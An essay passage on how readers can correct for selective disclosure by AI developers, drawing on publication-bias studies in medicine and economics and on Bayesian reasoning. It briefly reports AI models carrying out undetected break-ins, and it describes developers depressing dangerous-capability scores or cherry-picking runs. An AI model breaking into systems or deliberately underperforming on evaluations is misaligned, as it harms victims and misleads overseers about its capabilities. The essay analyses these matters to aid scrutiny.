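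The disclosure rate also depends on whether the company notices its problems. A company that notices half of its problems and discloses 60% of those has an overall disclosure rate of 30%, the same as a company that notices 30% and discloses them all. Anthropic's staff couldn't have disclosed the company's three break-ins before finding them, so the company's silence until late July would not have shown whether they were candid.

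Further silence is weaker evidence than it may seem. If a company has an independent 30% chance of disclosing a problem in each of four quarterly reports, four reports that don't mention it lower a reader's belief that the problem exists from 50% to 19%. But if the company is silent because its lawyers decided never to mention the problem, the second, third and fourth reports add no evidence, and the belief should stay at the 41% it reached after the first.

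Companies sometimes have a good reason not to disclose what they do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on public evidence that they were keeping their promises to the US government. The average score was 53%, but the average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it. A zero means that the search did not find sufficient public documentation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may keep a promise without publishing proof, and that security is one reason not to describe its defences. If well-defended companies keep quiet nearly as often as careless ones do, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and a zero should barely change a reader's view of how well a company protects its weights.

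### Why one flat discount is wrong

A simpler rule, such as taking 30% off everything developers claim, would fail. Medicine shows why, because researchers there can compare what companies published with all the results they had.

Drug companies that seek approval in the United States must report the results of all their mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including unpublished ones. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* describes a comparison of the FDA's data with the published data for 12 antidepressants. Using the FDA's data reduced the drugs' apparent benefit by between 10% (fluoxetine) and 41% (nefazodone). Every fluoxetine trial had been published, so even a company that publishes all its trials can present the results too favourably.

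The right discount also changes over time. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared those drugs with four newer ones. Journals had accurately reported 11% of the older drugs' unsuccessful trials and 47% of the newer drugs'. The inflation of the drugs' measured effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05. Countries and journals had begun to require companies to register trials, which may explain part of the improvement. A reader who applied the old correction to the new drugs would have corrected by twice as much as necessary. For antipsychotics, *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* found that the published benefit was only slightly higher than the FDA's figure, even though companies hadn't published 4 of the 24 trials.

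Even a single, unchanging filter calls for different corrections. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, consider readers who see only published results. If $\theta$ is the true effect, $x$ a result and $p(x)$ the chance that it gets into print, the probability of seeing $x$ among published results is

$$f_{\text{published}}(x\mid\theta)=\frac{p(x)}{E[p(X)\mid\theta]}\,f(x\mid\theta).$$

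The denominator is the average chance of publication when the true effect is $\theta$. It is small when most results would go unpublished and close to 1 when nearly all would be published.

One of their examples is a journal that prints every statistically significant result and a tenth of the others. A result is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, where a standard error is the typical size of a chance deviation. If the true effect is one standard error, the printed results average about 1.9 standard errors, nearly double the true effect. If the true effect is five standard errors, almost every result is significant, so the journal prints almost all of them and they average 5.0. Cutting both averages by 30% would leave the first too high and the second far too low.

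Selection doesn't always exaggerate results. For one set of studies on deworming and children's weight, Andrews and Kasy estimated that results *without* a significant benefit were more likely to be included, although the data were too noisy to rule out the possibility that there was no selection.

### A floor on the model's best work

If outsiders have verified that a model produced a result, the result shouldn't be discounted as evidence that the model can produce it. It sets a lower bound on the model's best performance but reveals little about its typical performance.

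The difference matters less to a user who can recognize a success. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a program in 1% of its runs. A user who can test each attempt automatically and runs the model 300 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one working attack. For that user, the rare success is nearly as good as a reliable one. If the model gave good legal advice just as rarely, a customer who couldn't tell good advice from bad would get bad advice 99 times out of 100.

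This also explains why AI can look more impressive in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the work, than in daily use. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggle to plan a wedding. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is consistent with that possibility.

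A verified result can also be well below the model's real limit, because the developer may not have tried anything harder or may have kept a better result to itself. The developer may also have a stronger model that it hasn't mentioned. An official who worries about what a company could do should therefore treat a verified result as the minimum. A customer should usually expect worse performance than the result the developer chose to publicize.

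### Capability and safety claims

Selection usually makes products look better and problems look rarer, so correcting for it means lowering estimates of product quality and raising estimates of how common problems are. If a developer publishes nine incidents and outsiders think it discloses 30% of its incidents, the best estimate of the total is 30. If they think it discloses 90%, the best estimate is ten.

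Readers may also need to correct scores on the same capability test in opposite directions, depending on what the developer uses them for. A high hacking score helps a developer advertise a model, but a low one helps it argue that the model is safe to use. A developer can lower the score without falsifying anything, by giving the model poor tools or stopping after a few attempts.

More attempts make a success less impressive, but they make a failure to succeed even once more informative. Suppose a model can carry out a dangerous task in one run out of ten. It has a 35% chance of failing all of ten runs, so "the model never succeeded" would mean little after such a short test. The chance that it fails 100 times in a row is less than 1 in 30,000.

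### Questions to ask

Outsiders rarely have numbers this neat, but six questions can give them a rough idea of the likelihood ratio.

*Could anyone check it?* A claim that outsiders could easily refute deserves some extra belief even before anyone has tried, because most companies would like to avoid the embarrassment of being corrected. Such a claim can still be wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. According to an article reposted on SoylentNews, the mathematician Thomas Bloom replied that GPT-5 had only found existing papers. Bloom's website lists a problem as open if he personally doesn't know of a solution. Weil's claim was specific enough for Bloom to correct immediately, and the researchers admitted their mistake.

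*How many attempts were there?* Attempts include discarded versions of the model and tests the company ran but didn't report. If the company doesn't give a number, readers can try several plausible ones, as in the showpiece example.

*Did the developer fix the measure beforehand?* Some journals review a study's plan before the researchers collect data, and decide on that basis whether to publish. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* cites a comparison of 71 such studies with 152 ordinary ones. The main results were negative in 56% of the studies reviewed in advance and 4% of the ordinary ones. Researchers may choose advance review for riskier ideas, which could explain part of the gap. But the gap is large enough to suggest that ordinary journals were missing many negative results.

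Harm to the speaker makes a claim more credible only if a speaker with a false claim would be less willing to accept that harm. OpenAI's publication of its perplexity scores informed rivals, but it may also have pleased investors, so readers should weigh the harm to OpenAI against the benefit.

An admission is stronger evidence of candor when the company makes it unprompted. Suppose a candid company would volunteer an incident 90% of the time and a guarded one 30%. An unprompted admission then triples the odds that the company is candid. Once a victim has gone public, nearly every company will admit its part. If 99% of candid companies and 95% of guarded ones would do so, the admission hardly changes the odds. The table of incidents from summer 2026 contains both kinds of admission.

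*What usual item is missing?* The best comparison is with the same developer's earlier disclosures. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. The amount of safety information depended mostly on who had made the model and hardly at all on the model's popularity. Those models are free to download, so developers of unreleased models may behave differently. But if their habits vary as much, a missing section is more suspicious from a developer that always includes it than from one that never has.

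Readers should also wait until a disclosure is complete before counting what is missing. Yudkowsky (2007), in a comment under his essay, illustrated this with a salesman who lists signs that a box contains a diamond. Each sign raises the listener's belief that it does, but that belief drops when the salesman stops, because no more signs are coming.

### Four disclosures

Anyone could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with an internal version of Claude, and mathematicians had set the problem in the nineteenth century. The disclosure is therefore very strong evidence that a system inside Anthropic could help solve an extremely hard problem, but much weaker evidence that other mathematicians would have similar success with Claude. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted that the announcement didn't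 say which version Alpöge had used, so readers couldn't tell when, or whether, they could try it.

The version of o3 that OpenAI previewed solved 25.2% of the FrontierMath problems, but the released model solved about 10%. Epoch AI had written the test beforehand, but OpenAI chose how much computing power to use. The higher score was strong evidence that OpenAI could reach 25% with enough computing power, but almost no evidence that customers would get the same performance, because OpenAI could have announced the score whether or not it meant to sell a model with those settings.

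Anthropic was the first to disclose its models' three break-ins, which the victims hadn't noticed, and this is good evidence of candour. But Anthropic found the break-ins only after OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face prompted it to look, so the disclosure is poor evidence that it would notice the next one. The search could also have missed some, so there may have been more than three.

In August 2026 Anthropic described its internal Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Nobody outside the company could check this, and some of the usual tests were reportedly missing. Anthropic had reasons to make the model sound strong to investors and modest to rivals and regulators. When the likely direction of the error is unknown, it is best to keep the stated value as a central estimate and allow a wide range on both sides. Marking the claim down would assume that Anthropic had exaggerated.

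### Guessing the inputs

One weakness of the method is that readers have to guess most of the numbers. In the showpiece example, a reader who starts at 10% and suspects 50 hidden attempts ends at 11%, while one who starts at 40% and suspects five ends at 71%. Neither is unreasonable, and the formula provides no way to tell which is right.

The calculation still shows the two readers where they disagree. If they learned that the developer had made only one attempt, their estimates would move to 40% and 80%. They would still disagree, but both would think better of the model than before. A reader who reports only "about 30%" leaves out this information, so it is better to give the range and the assumption that matters most.

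Researchers can sometimes estimate how strongly results were selected for publication. Andrews and Kasy use experiments that other scientists have repeated. Without selection, a significant original followed by an insignificant repeat should be as common as the reverse. If the first pattern is 30 times as common, significant originals were 30 times as likely to be published. Using a version of this method on experiments in economics and psychology, they estimated that significant results were over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones.

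Testers could do the same for AI by rerunning a large, random set of announced scores on the same models with the same settings. The few matched pairs available for models such as o3 aren't enough, because the model or its settings usually changed between the announcement and the rerun. The method estimates how much more likely developers are to publish one result than another, but not what share of all their results they publish. It could therefore help readers interpret a published score, but not the lack of one.

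### When developers adapt

Developers can learn which disclosures convince sceptical readers and produce more of them. If readers trust a report of "three successes in ten runs", a developer whose model succeeds 5% of the time can run it 60 times, get three successes on average, and publish those three with seven of the failures, which make the record look honest.

*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) models this kind of imitation. It assumes that the data a sender submits are real but may be incomplete, and that completeness is harder to verify than authenticity. Senders with poor results and a lot of data drop unfavourable observations until the rest resembles an honest record of a better result. The audience knows this, so it is more sceptical of every such record. This scepticism harms honest senders with good results or little data, who disclose everything and still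 aren't fully believed. In AI, such a sender could be a small laboratory that could afford only ten runs.

In Gao's model, the sender loses the opportunity to mislead as the audience becomes certain how much data the sender has. Larger samples also help, because a sender that drops results has fewer left to show. To fake 30 successes in 100 runs, the developer in the example would need about 600 runs. A rich company may still be able to afford that, so a budget that outsiders set and monitor protects better than a large sample alone.

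Announcing a test in advance doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) models a sender who first runs an experiment whose result everyone sees, and who may then run more in private and reveal only the outcomes it likes. A developer could similarly publish a disappointing score it had promised alongside six flattering, unrequested ones. Readers should give the promised score its full weight and treat the other six as selectively reported.

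Readers can at least reward disclosures that are hard to imitate, such as complete lists of tests from independent testers, because a developer has to do well on those tests to benefit. If readers reward any admission of a fault, developers will admit to trivial ones.

### When sceptics were wrong

People have also erred by doubting too much. The Metaculus forecasters who expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2035 were about nine years too late. Mowshowitz adds that many forecasters don't update their forecasts, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though not close to 2026.

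The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) had also raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months, so both groups seem to have concluded that their earlier forecasts were too low. Readers can't solve this problem by trusting one group over the other, at least on older evidence. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 questions about AI and other risks that they had answered in 2022.

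This doesn't prove that the forecasters discounted developers' claims too much, because they may have started with the wrong idea of how fast AI was improving. Famous sceptical mistakes are also a selected sample. Mowshowitz links to a list of failed predictions that AI would hit a wall, but people are less likely to compile a list of such predictions that came true.

Forecasters can also be too optimistic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that they overestimated progress on one benchmark, though this may have been due to chance. After the Riemann proof, a prediction market on whether P versus NP, another famous mathematical problem, would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction.

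Yudkowsky's essay warns against using selection as an excuse to dismiss any evidence one dislikes. A sceptic who already knows the best arguments against a claim can't assume there are more just because a company has made a selective case for it, and still has to weigh the facts in that case.

Weak evidence accumulates, so ignoring it can be expensive. Suppose a hospital can buy protection against AI-assisted attacks for $1 million. Without it, the hospital will lose $4 million if the new model is a real advance, so protection is worth buying if the chance of an advance is above 25%. The hospital initially puts that chance at 20%. The developer then publishes three showpieces on unrelated tasks, each the best of 20 hidden attempts. Each multiplies the odds of an advance by only 1.56, but together they raise the chance to 49%, and the expected loss without protection is about $1.9 million.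 A manager who dismisses each showpiece because the developer picked it will still put the chance at 20% and won't buy the protection.
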